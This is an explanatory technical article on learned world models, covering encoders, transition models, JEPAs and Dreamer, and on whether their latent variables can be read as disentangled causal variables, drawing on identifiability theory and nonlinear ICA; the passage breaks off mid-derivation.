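# Disentangled causal latent variables in learned world models, and how far they can be read as interpretable states

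## What a world model is and what its latent state contains

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990, for recurrent neural networks that predicted what an agent would encounter next. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play video games inside simulations that the model produced. World models are useful because an agent can try actions inside the model instead of on a real robot, where mistakes waste time and damage equipment.

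Many world models compress each camera image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how that list will change instead of predicting the next image directly from the last one. Each number in the list is a latent. Training does not label one latent as the position of an object and another as the state of a switch. A person who wants to read the latent state has to work out what the numbers stand for, and may find that no single number stands for anything a person would name.

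### One observation, one predicted step

A camera might look down on a robot arm at a table with a cup and a knife on it. A lamp with a switch hangs above the table. About ten numbers could describe what matters to the robot: where the cup is, where the knife is and which way its blade points, where the gripper is, and whether the lamp is on. The camera's 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, none of which alone gives the cup's position.

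Suppose the robot is about to push the cup five centimetres to the left. The encoder, the first part of the world model, turns the current image into a latent state. The transition model (many papers call it the predictor or the dynamics model) takes that latent state together with the planned push and returns a guess at the next latent state. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the two parts as two equations:

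zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the image at time t, aₜ is the action, zₜ is the latent state (192 numbers in the paper's model), and the hat marks a prediction. Some world models add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image, so that a person can see the cup five centimetres further left on the predicted table.

During training, the robot carries out the push, the camera takes the next image, and the encoder turns that image into zₜ₊₁. The training procedure then adjusts the networks to bring the predicted latent state closer to zₜ₊₁. A single image shows where the cup is but not how fast it is sliding, so the transition model usually also uses the last few latent states or a running summary of the past.

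To look further ahead, the model repeatedly takes its own prediction as the next input, which produces a rollout. To plan with rollouts, Maes and colleagues encode an image of the goal, such as the cup on its saucer, and sample many sequences of actions. They roll out each sequence, keep those whose final latent state is closest to the goal's, and sample new sequences similar to those. Errors accumulate over a rollout, so the robot carries out only the first few actions before it plans again. The procedure only compares lists of numbers, so it can work without anyone knowing what any single latent means.

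### Models that reconstruct and models that only predict

Dreamer is the best-known line of world models with a decoder. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, whose state combines a recurrent part hₜ, which carries past information forward, with a random part zₜ, which the encoder samples after receiving the current image. The transition model predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. Other small networks use both parts to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself. The decoder is there to shape the latents, since the agent can act without needing reconstructed images. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, the reconstruction loss makes all information about the observation pass through the hidden state. When Hafner and colleagues switched off either the learning signal from reconstruction or the signals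 from reward and value on 14 tasks, they found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

A latent state trained to reconstruct images has to hold whatever the picture holds, including the grain of the wood and the shadow of the lamp. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, whose world model is learned in two stages. A tokenizer first learns to compress video frames and rebuild them, and a dynamics model then learns to predict the tokenizer's latents from earlier latents and actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but this result is little evidence of how its latents divide up the world. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, point out that a tokenizer of this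 kind learns without seeing actions or rewards, so its latent has no explicit mechanism for separating what the agent can control from what it cannot. For a robot working at a table, the same numbers in the latent may encode both a cup that the gripper can push and a patch of sunlight that it cannot.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, do without the decoder. Yann LeCun proposed them in 2022, and the two equations above are the complete design of the one that Maes and colleagues built. Their model only has to predict its own next latent state, so nothing obliges the encoder to keep the grain of the wood. The difficulty is that the task has a trivial solution. An encoder that gives the same list of numbers for every image makes prediction perfect and the latents useless, a failure that researchers call collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term in the training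 loss. They project the latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalise the model when the values along a direction depart from a bell curve. A constant latent state fails that test at once. (The bell-curve constraint comes from an earlier method, LeJEPA, for which there are also formal results about which latents a model recovers.)

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains latent prediction and action selection together. It raises the success rate on visual planning tasks that involve contact from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%, and on long-horizon tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. But a JEPA is harder for a person to follow than a Dreamer. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this as a drawback of the whole approach, because the model produces no images and its latent vectors are opaque to any downstream system that hasn't learned to use them. A decoder would only partly solve this.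 It would show the predicted scene, but not which latents produced each object in it.

### What experiments find in the latents

The latents contain a good deal of information about the scene, even without a decoder. Maes and colleagues tested this on Push-T, a two-dimensional task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. They trained probes, small models that predict a known physical quantity from the 192 latents, and correlated each probe's output with the true value.

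| Quantity | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Block's location | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |

A linear probe can only take a fixed weighted sum of the latents, so the lower figure for the angle suggests that the model encodes the angle less linearly than the locations. Maes and colleagues also trained a decoder on the latents after training the model, which had not involved reconstruction, and the decoder recovered the scene. In rollouts of a robot arm with a cube, it reproduced the general layout but lost finer details such as the angle of the gripper.

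Another of their experiments measured surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. When an object jumped to a random place partway through a recording, surprise rose sharply in all three environments tested. When an object changed colour instead, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This is consistent with a latent state that holds more information about position than about appearance, although the test measures prediction error and not the contents of any latent.

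These results show that the latent state contains the information, but not that the information is in one place. A probe uses all 192 numbers at once and is trained on the correct answers, so it could recover the block's location with near-perfect accuracy even if every latent mixed the block with the agent. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, express the same reservation about the Dreamer line, whose learned states need not have any explicit causal or semantic interpretation.

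### Seeing and doing

The word "causal" needs some machinery. A structural causal model is a set of variables with one rule for each, and the rule gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some chance. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the rule for a variable Xᵢ as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, its "parents", and Uᵢ for everything the model leaves unexplained. The lamp over the robot's table makes a model with three variables:

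- switch := on or off, with equal chance
- lamp := lit if the switch is on and the bulb works (9 times in 10)
- image := bright if the lamp is lit or the sun is shining in (2 times in 10)

The sign ":=" has a direction. Changing something on the right changes the left, and the reverse does not hold.

Suppose somebody observes that the camera image is bright. The image is bright 92% of the time with the switch on and 20% of the time with it off, so this observation raises the probability that the switch is on from 50% to about 82%. Now suppose somebody intervenes instead, turning up the camera's exposure until the image is bright whatever the lamp does. The probability that the switch is on remains 50%, because nobody has touched the switch or learned anything about it. In the model, this intervention replaces the third rule with "image := bright". It is usually written do(image = bright),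 to distinguish it from seeing that the image is bright. Schölkopf and colleagues give the everyday example that open umbrellas suggest it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

Fixing a variable at a constant is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes the rule that sets the variable but keeps its dependence on other variables. For example, fitting a more reliable bulb might raise how often the switch lights the lamp from 9 times in 10 to 99 in 100. Neither kind of intervention changes the other rules, so a new bulb does not affect how often the sun shines in. Schölkopf and colleagues treat this independence of the rules as the mark of a causal description, and they note that passive data may not be enough to reveal it. We can tell from a log of the switch and the lamp that the two go together, but without further assumptions we cannot tell which one controls the other,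 or whether something else controls both.

A world model's prediction of what follows an action is often a prediction about an intervention, and Kori and Russo give the conditions under which this holds. The prediction given a state and an action matches the effect of performing that action if the actions in the training data were random, or at least if no hidden factor influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. The data must also contain each action in the states that matter. For example, a human operator might record the training data for the robot's table and push the cup only when she knows it is empty, which the overhead camera cannot see. Every push in the recordings then sends the cup sliding. The model learns that pushed cups slide, which is true of the cups the operator chose to push, but its prediction fails when the robot pushes a full one.

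### From pixels back to variables

Work on causal models traditionally began with known variables. An economist, for example, has data on prices and wages and asks which drives which. Raw images do not come divided into variables like these. In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme of causal representation learning, which aims to recover causal variables from raw observations such as images. They said that it should also address how to learn world models that support intervention and planning.

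Their formulation is short. A small number of causal variables S₁, …, Sₙ produce the observation X through an unknown function G:

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

For the robot, the mixing function G comprises the light, the lens and the sensor, which together turn ten facts about a table into 150,528 pixel values. Causal representation learning tries to undo G when G is unknown. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) also requires G to be injective, meaning that two different states never give the same image. This requirement fails whenever the cup hides the knife. No method can then determine the knife's position from that one image, though a model with memory may still recover it.

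Because each pixel mixes several causal variables, a small causal change can alter much of an image. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger moving and a cube falling, which changes many pixels but only a couple of causal variables. The lamp is a more extreme case, since flipping the switch changes one variable and its effects but alters nearly every pixel. They suggest using this contrast to find the causal variables. If most events change only a few variables, a representation in which most events change only a few latents is more likely to have found the right ones. Finding them also requires suitable data. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) argue that passive observation alone is not enough, and prove that, under mild assumptions, pairs of images from before and after an intervention are.

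Correlation between objects is another difficulty, because much of the older work on separating latents looked for factors that vary independently. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of forks and knives, which tend to appear together but which a good representation should still keep separate. They also say that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are available. A robot that only pushes cups can represent each one as a point, but a robot that has to pick them up must also represent where the handle is.

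Suppose the robot's world model has finished training, and an engineer notices that latent 17 rises whenever the cup moves to the right. She labels it "cup position". But the knife lay beside the cup in every recording, so latent 17 could equally well be following the knife, or the midpoint between the two, and the label would still have looked correct on every image she checked. In that case, reading the latent as the cup's position would give the wrong answer the first time the robot moved the knife without the cup. What would make it correct to read a latent as "cup position"?

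## What it means for a latent to be a readable causal variable

An engineer who labels latent 17 "cup position" is making several claims at once, and it is easy to take evidence for the weakest of them as evidence for the label. The weakest claim is that the latent state contains the information. If S₁, …, Sₙ are the causal variables and z is the whole list of latents, then some function h, however complicated, recovers the variable from the list:

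Sᵢ = h(z)

A probe is an attempt to learn h, so the near-perfect probes on Push-T support this claim.

Linear recovery is a stronger claim. It requires the latents to be a fixed weighted mixture of the causal variables,

z = AS + b

where A is an invertible matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. (This form assumes as many latents as variables.) Each variable is then a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, but any one latent may still contain a little of everything.

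Separation rules that out. Each latent depends on one causal variable alone, and every variable of interest has a latent:

zⱼ = μⱼ(S_π(j))

Here π(j) is the number of the variable that latent j holds, and μⱼ is a one-to-one function, such as a change of sign or scale. If μⱼ is curved, separation can hold without linear recovery. For example, a latent equal to the cube of the cup's position holds one variable, but no weighted sum of the latents gives the position exactly.

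A latent is readable to a person if she can name it in her own terms, predict how it will respond when the named thing changes, and draw correct conclusions from it. No formula in z and S alone can express readability, because two people may divide up the same table differently.

### A cup and a knife, rotated by 30 degrees

Suppose only two things matter: the cup's position c and the knife's position k along the edge of the table. Measure both from the middle, in units that give each a variance of 1, and let them vary independently. The model has learned two latents, which are the true positions rotated by 30 degrees:

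z₁ = 0.87c + 0.50k

z₂ = −0.50c + 0.87k

A linear probe on both latents recovers the cup's position c perfectly, because c = 0.87z₁ − 0.50z₂. But separation fails, because neither latent alone determines c. The best single latent, z₁, has a correlation of 0.866 with c, so it explains 75% of the variance in the cup's position.

The failure matters most when somebody changes a latent by hand. If the engineer raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ alone, the new latent state represents a scene in which the cup has moved by 0.87 and the knife by 0.5. She wanted to know what happens when only the cup moves, but the model will predict what happens when both objects move. A planner that compares latent states by distance would choose the same actions with or without the rotation, because rotation preserves distances.

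The fault is fairly easy to see when the positions are independent. If the knife usually lay near the cup, so that the two positions had a correlation of 0.9, z₁ would explain 97% of the variance in the cup's position, but raising z₁ by 1 would still move the knife by 0.5.

### Separate variables and separate latents

"Disentangled" has two meanings, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define with interventions. A set of variables is disentangled if forcing some of them to new values leaves the others as they were. Writing C for whatever common causes the variables share, the condition is

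p(Sᵢ | C, do(other variables = s′)) = p(Sᵢ | C)

Disentangled variables can still be correlated, like the positions of a cup and a knife that somebody always lays side by side.

A representation, on the other hand, is disentangled if each latent carries information about at most one variable. To test this, Marconato and colleagues use a measure from earlier work by Suter and others. Set variable Sᵢ to a value s and record the distribution of latent zⱼ. Then hold Sᵢ at s, force all the other variables to values s′, and record the distribution again. The post-interventional disagreement, PIDA, is the distance d between the two:

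PIDA = d( p(zⱼ | do(Sᵢ = s)), p(zⱼ | do(Sᵢ = s, others = s′)) )

EMPIDA takes the worst case over s′ and averages it over s. If it is zero, changes to the other variables do not affect zⱼ as long as Sᵢ is held fixed. The representation is disentangled if every latent has some variable for which EMPIDA is zero.

The rotated latents fail this test. Suppose neither object can go more than two units from the middle of the table, and let d be the difference between averages. With the cup held at s, the average of z₁ is 0.87s. Forcing the knife to the far end shifts that average to 0.87s + 1, so EMPIDA for the cup and z₁ is 1. Holding the knife and moving the cup gives an EMPIDA of 1.73 for the knife and z₁, which is worse. The lowest EMPIDA for z₁ is therefore 1, and the same holds for z₂. Without the rotation, the lowest EMPIDA for each latent would be 0.

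A latent that never changes also gets a perfect 0, because nothing disturbs it. Disentanglement in this sense guards against mixing but not missing information, so separation, as defined above, also requires each variable to have its own latent.

### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues compare naming latents to a game. A person has knobs that each control one factor in the scene, and a display of the latents. She turns the cup knob, watches which latent moves, and names that latent "cup position". Both of the rotated latents move whichever knob she turns, so she has no good reason to call either one "cup position". In practice, labelled examples usually take the place of knobs.

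Separation makes the game easier, but she may still be unable to finish it. Suppose a latent depends only on the cup, but as if training had cut the table into ten strips and shuffled their order. Its EMPIDA would be zero, but as she slid the cup steadily to the right, the latent would jump up and down, and she could not predict its next value. A latent that holds the cup's distance from the middle of the table also has an EMPIDA of zero, but she cannot tell from it whether the cup is on the left or the right.

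For this reason Marconato and colleagues require more than disentanglement. They require alignment (concept alignment, to distinguish it from other uses of the word), which has two conditions. First, fixing one factor must fix the corresponding latent whatever the other factors do, which they prove is equivalent to disentanglement. Second, the latent's average value must always rise, or always fall, as the factor increases. The shuffled strips fail the second condition, so concept alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

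Rotating latents does not always make them harder to read. Marconato, Passerini and Teso note in *GlanceNets* (2022) that rotating a coordinate system gives another intuitive coordinate system. For example, two latents that hold the cup's position along the table's diagonals, instead of along its edges, mix the two original coordinates but are still easy to read. Latents become hard to read when they mix things that a person thinks of separately, such as the cup and the knife. The 2023 definition therefore lets variables mix within a block, provided that a person can understand what the mixture does. "Nose shape" and "sky colour" would make a bad block. Marconato and colleagues concede that no formula settles which mixtures a person can follow, and propose user studies to find out.

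They also concede that an inattentive or overloaded person can misread perfectly aligned latents. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect everywhere. For example, someone who uses a model to sort ripe apples from unripe ones needs its "red" to match hers, but may never need its "blue" to match.

### Concepts that influence one another

Many human concepts affect one another, so turning one knob can move several things. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, for example, and anyone who knows what "temperature" means expects this. Marconato and colleagues consider a model with three latents: the temperature in Celsius, the temperature in Fahrenheit, and the colour. Turning the temperature knob moves all three, while turning the colour knob, for instance by painting the metal, moves only the third. Their definition still holds in this case because the latents change together exactly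 when the metal's temperature and colour do. It also allows two copies of the temperature, since the person can trace both back to the same concept.

A different problem arises when the engineer changes a latent instead of the scene. A world model has its own rules for how one latent affects another, and those rules can be wrong even if every latent is labeled correctly. Suppose one latent tracks the switch for the lamp over the robot's table, another tracks the lamp, and both labels are correct on every image. The engineer sets the switch latent to "on" and rolls the model forward. If the transition model predicts the lamp latent only from that latent's past values, the model predicts that the lamp stays off, and she wrongly concludes that the switch doesn't work.

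She needs two procedures to give the same result. In one, she flips the real switch, lets the scene respond and then reads the latents. In the other, she sets the switch latent and lets the model respond. If the results always match, the model's rules are a causal abstraction of hers. Marconato and colleagues use the metal example to show that concept alignment alone does not guarantee this. Reading a single state correctly therefore requires less of a world model than reasoning about what would happen if that state were different, and only such reasoning makes full use of the model.

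### Two readers and one table

Marconato and colleagues give the example of the word "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but is useless to a patient. They also point out that the factors that produce an image need not be anybody's concepts. The biology that ripens an apple helps cause its appearance, but most people who look at the apple see that it is red.

The cup and the knife show how far this can go. Suppose a second engineer designs the trays on which the robot carries things. She thinks of the table in terms of the midpoint between the cup and the knife, and the gap between them. A rotation of 45 degrees would give

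z₁ = 0.71(c + k)

z₂ = 0.71(k − c)

which are her two concepts, up to scale. She can name both latents at once. For her colleague, who thinks in terms of the cup and the knife, these latents are as mixed as two latents can be, and the unrotated ones that he finds clear are just as mixed for her. A disentanglement score computed against his list of variables would tell her nothing useful. Both descriptions contain the same information, so it is fair to ask whether either of them has a better claim to be causal.

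### Which variables count as causal

Philosophers of science call this the problem of variable choice. Different sets of variables for the same system can lead to different causal conclusions, and some sets are worse than others. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* opens with a hypothetical trial that uses diet to hold one group of patients at a high level of total cholesterol and another at a medium level, and finds 20% less heart disease in the medium group. We cannot conclude that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease, because the total consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The same medium total can come from quite different amounts of each, so setting total cholesterol to medium does not determine what happens to the patient.

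A rotated latent has the same defect. In the real scene, someone can raise z₁ by 1 by moving the cup 1.15 units or the knife 2 units, and only one of these might spill the coffee. Dong discusses a constraint that James Woodward and others have adopted: a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that effect. By this standard, "cup position" is a better variable than z₁ for predicting spills. But the standard is relative to the effect, and Dong notes that total cholesterol might be a good variable for some other health outcome. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, also illustrate how standard causal search methods make mistakes when the variables are ill-defined.

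In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) take a set of elementary actions as given and use it to define causal structure. They do this to avoid a circularity. To say that an action intervenes on X alone, we have to know that it affected everything else only through X, and for that we already need a causal model. In their definition, X causes Y if each elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

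On this view, the natural variables are the ones the robot's actions can change one at a time, so the dispute between the two engineers depends on what the robot can do. If it has a gripper that pushes one object at a time, the variables are the cup's position and the knife's position. If it has a sliding tray and a wedge instead, they are the midpoint and the gap between the two objects. The tray moves both objects together, which changes only the midpoint, and the wedge pushes them equally far apart, which changes only the gap.

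Even the direction of causation can depend on which variables are acted on. Janzing and Garrido Mejia take four quantities, where X₁ causes Y₁ and, separately, Y₂ causes X₂, and then average the two Xs and the two Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ correctly finds that the average X influences the average Y, while someone who changes X₂ and Y₂ correctly finds that the average Y influences the average X. In any world model whose latents average over details, what a latent causes may therefore be undefined until we specify how the latent is changed.

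An easy way to avoid the difficulty is to treat the robot's actions as the only things anyone intervenes on and make no claims about causes inside the scene. Janzing and Garrido Mejia object that this gives up on understanding what happens inside the system. It would also leave the engineer with only the actions to name.

The task matters as well as the actions, and Kori and Russo include it in their definition of a causal world model. The definition has five parts: the possible observations, the possible actions, the possible latent states, a set of probabilities linking them, and a utility that scores each action in each state. The latent state describes entities and the relations between them. For a robot with a red and a blue block, it would include each block's position and whether the red one leans on the blue one. The probabilities serve as the encoder, the transition model and the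 decoder.

Kori and Russo then ask how much of such a model the data can determine. Demanding exact agreement between two models that fit the same data would be too strict. One model might store the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, while another does the reverse, and the two would make the same predictions and decisions. They propose instead to state, part by part, which differences are harmless:

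| Part of the model | Differences that leave two models equivalent |
|---|---|
| Latent state | An invertible linear mixture plus constants; under stronger assumptions, only order, scale and offset |
| Entities | Which slot holds which entity |
| Transitions | The same translation of states before and after the step |
| Causal graph | The direction of arrows that observational data cannot settle |
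| Utility | None, once states have been matched |

In Kori and Russo's view, the right target is the weakest equivalence that preserves what the task requires. A linear mixture of the latents can be harmless for planning. If the transitions, actions and utility all follow the same translation between two models, the models' best policies correspond and earn the same expected utility. Kori and Russo note that reading a group of latents as a named attribute of an entity also requires the translation to keep that group intact. The 30-degree rotation of the cup and the knife can therefore be harmless for planning and still prevent the latents from being read as named attributes of either object.

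### What competent behaviour proves about an agent's world model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that sounds like the claim that an agent must contain the right causal variables if it copes well enough with a changing world. If that claim were true, we might not need to inspect the latents.

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. An experimenter changes the environment by local interventions, which force, shift or flip a variable's value without regard to the other variables, or by random mixtures of these. The experimenter tells the agent which change was made, and the agent responds with a policy. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not affect the parts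 of the environment on which utility depends, and that the best policy is not the same in every environment. They prove that for almost all such tasks, an observer who knows the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions can work out the complete causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable upstream of the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model that may miss some weak causal links. When the regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it.

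The lamp example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent has to guess, without looking, whether the lamp is lit, and scores a point if it is right. The experimenter announces that she will force the switch on with probability q and off otherwise. Since the lamp lights 9 times in 10 with the switch on and never with it off, it is lit with probability 0.9q. The best guess changes from "dark" to "lit" when 0.9q passes one half, at q = 5/9. An observer who knows that the lamp stays dark when the switch is off, but doesn't know how reliable the bulb is, can find the q at which the agent changes its guess and calculate the bulb's reliability as 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. The full proof repeats this calculation with other mixtures of interventions, working upstream from the utility one variable at a time.

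The result establishes only that the policy contains the information in a causal model. Richens and Everitt call the two "informationally equivalent". An observer reconstructs the causal model from the agent's behaviour, using a list of variables that the observer supplies. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a blog post about the theorem, objects that a world model ought to be part of how the agent thinks, with its own variables, and that the proof does not show that the agent uses anything like the reconstructed graph. An observer could question the same person about health in terms of sodium intake and arterial stiffness, or in terms of dietary habits and life expectancy, and reconstruct a different graph each time.

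A theorem about behaviour alone cannot establish whether an agent represents the cup and the knife in separate latents. Suppose one agent does. A second agent has the same latents rotated by 30 degrees, so that each mixes the cup and the knife, and it undoes the rotation before deciding. Both agents make the same decisions, so an observer of their behaviour reconstructs the same causal model from both.

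The blog post also objects that this agent is told about each change, whereas real agents have to discover changes through their senses. But as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so the harder task requires at least as much knowledge as the easier one. The result also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes a robot that pushes cups, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions do. A more serious limitation is that the agent must handle local interventions on every variable in the environment, and less capable agents may know less. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a myopic agent, whose goal is only the immediate result,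 can be optimal without learning how the environment changes from one step to the next.

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to show more than that information is present. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network represented the board linearly, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses what it represents, which behaviour alone could not show. It does not show that the network represents each square separately, since a linear representation can spread each square over many of the network's internal numbers.

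## Why good prediction does not determine the latents, and what does

A world model whose latents mix the cup and the knife can predict every image as well as a model that keeps them apart. Let s be the true state of the table, G the mixing function that turns it into an image, and F the rule that gives the next state after an action a. Take any reversible transformation f of the state, such as a rotation, and build a second model with latents z = f(s) and these rules:

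zₜ₊₁ = f(F(f⁻¹(zₜ), aₜ))

oₜ = G(f⁻¹(zₜ))

The second model undoes the transformation, applies the true rule, and transforms the result again. It predicts the same images as the first after every sequence of actions, so we cannot tell from a low prediction error which of the two we have trained.

We want identifiability, a guarantee that every model with a perfect fit to the data recovers the same variables, up to a stated ambiguity. Under linear identifiability, a latent may still be a linear mixture of several variables, while component-wise identifiability guarantees that each latent corresponds to only one. Both kinds require a constraint on the latents besides good prediction, and the oldest candidate is independence. If the cup and the knife vary independently in the recordings, we could accept only models whose latents vary independently too.

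Independence can identify the latents when the mixing is linear. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory, called independent component analysis (ICA). Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the variables themselves. Searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the data therefore recovers the original variables, up to order, sign and scale. The search fails for Gaussian variables, because rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance produces independent Gaussians again. A camera is far from linear, and nonlinear mixing has the same problem for variables of any distribution, because they can be transformed into other independent variables.

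### How to hide a rotation

Suppose the cup and the knife lie independently at uniformly random places along a table one metre long, and that in one scene the cup is at 0.90 and the knife at 0.50. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give a construction that mixes the two positions without leaving a trace:

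1. Replace each position with its percentile, the share of scenes in which that object lies further left. For uniform positions on a one-metre table the numbers stay the same, 0.90 and 0.50.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. This gives 1.28 and 0.
3. Rotate the pair by 30 degrees. This gives 0.87 × 1.28 = 1.11 and −0.50 × 1.28 = −0.64.
4. Turn the results back into percentiles, 0.87 and 0.26.
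5. Turn the percentiles back into positions, which are again 0.87 and 0.26.

The rotation in step 3 leaves two independent standard Gaussians, so the new latents at the end are independent and uniform, as the true positions were. But each new latent mixes both true positions. If the knife alone moves from 0.50 to 0.90, the first latent changes from 0.87 to 0.96 and the second from 0.26 to 0.68.

It remains to make the images come out right. Call the five steps together f, and replace the mixing function G with

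G̃(z) = G(f⁻¹(z))

so that G̃(f(s)) = G(s) for every scene. Since f(s) has the same distribution as s, drawing latents from that distribution and passing them through G̃ produces every image with the same probability as before. Nothing in a collection of independently sampled images can favour G over G̃. Almost any other angle would have served as well, so there are infinitely many such models.

Locatello and colleagues prove their theorem for two or more independent variables that have a density, and they expect a similar result for variables that are not independent. In the altered model, every latent depends on every variable almost everywhere. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that any model that assigns its latents one fixed distribution is unidentifiable, whatever that distribution is.

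The negative result is much older than modern deep learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised slightly in 1999. In Darmois's version, the first latent can be any quantity, such as the midpoint between the cup and the knife. The second is the percentile of the cup's position among all scenes with the same midpoint. That percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the midpoint is, so the two latents are independent, and together they determine the scene. Any quantity computed from the scene can therefore pass as an "independent component".

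### Twelve thousand models without labels

An impossibility theorem about all conceivable mixing functions may not matter in practice, because real images have structure and a network's architecture might happen to favour the right latents. Locatello and colleagues tested this on variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into latents and rebuild them while keeping the latents close to a chosen distribution. They compared six methods that add a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, training each at six penalty strengths from 50 random starting points (seeds) on seven data sets of simple images, such as sprites and cars. This gave 12,600 models, all with ten latents and the same architecture. The true factors behind the images were known, so they could grade the models with six disentanglement scores.

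On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good seed was often enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore one with a better setting. As intended, the penalties made latents sampled from the encoder less correlated. But people usually use the encoder's average output as the representation, and for most methods its coordinates became more correlated as the penalty grew.

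This would matter less if practitioners could pick out the good runs, but Locatello and colleagues found no quantity computable without labels, such as reconstruction error, that reliably identified them. They also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. The chosen model matched or beat a randomly selected one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the score changed as well, which is little better than chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusion.

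These were models of single images, though, with no time and no actions. A robot's recordings contain both.

### Change over time

If the cup and the knife move independently, the cup's position now is independent of the knife's position both now and at every earlier moment. We can require the same of the latents, which is a much stronger condition than independence within each image. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, prove that this condition gives component-wise identifiability if each variable depends sufficiently on its own past, in a way that differs from a Gaussian process. The order of the variables remains unknown, and each is recovered only up to a transformation that always rises or always falls. For Gaussian variables, their method undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

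A small case shows what goes wrong with Gaussians. Let the cup's position c and the knife's position k, each with a variance of 1, drift back towards the middle of the table with some Gaussian noise:

cₜ₊₁ = ρ_c cₜ + noise

kₜ₊₁ = ρ_k kₜ + noise

Rotating the two by 30 degrees gives the same z₁ and z₂ as in the earlier example. The covariance between z₁ at one step and z₂ at the step before is 0.43(ρ_k − ρ_c). If the cup moves slowly (ρ_c = 0.9) and the knife faster (ρ_k = 0.5), the covariance is −0.17. The past of one latent then carries information about the future of the other, which reveals the rotation.

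If both rates are 0.9, the covariance is zero at this delay and at every longer one. The rotated latents obey the same two equations as the true positions, with the same kind of noise, so no amount of video would distinguish them. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that no criterion based only on the distribution of the latents can detect such a rotation, and they look instead at how the observations depend on each latent. Similar rates can plausibly occur in practice. For example, two identical cups that the same robot pushes at random will have nearly the same rate, and Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many settings to require that all variables have different temporal statistics.

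### An extra observed variable

Changes in the latents' behaviour from one period to another can also help identify them. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* trains a network to tell which segment of a recording an observation came from, and shows that the learned features, after linear ICA, match the original variables up to a transformation of each variable on its own. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) generalizes this by replacing the time segment with any observed variable u, provided the latents are independent given u. Khemakhem and colleagues build this idea into a variational autoencoder, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), where u could be a time index, a noisy class label or the previous observations.

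Suppose u is the recording session. In the first session, the cup and the knife vary equally. In the second, the operator moves the cup more, so its standard deviation is twice the knife's. The rotated latents are uncorrelated in the first session but have a correlation of −0.54 in the second, which violates the requirement that latents be independent within each session.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that turns this into a count of equations. Assume that in session u the log-probability of each variable is, apart from a constant,

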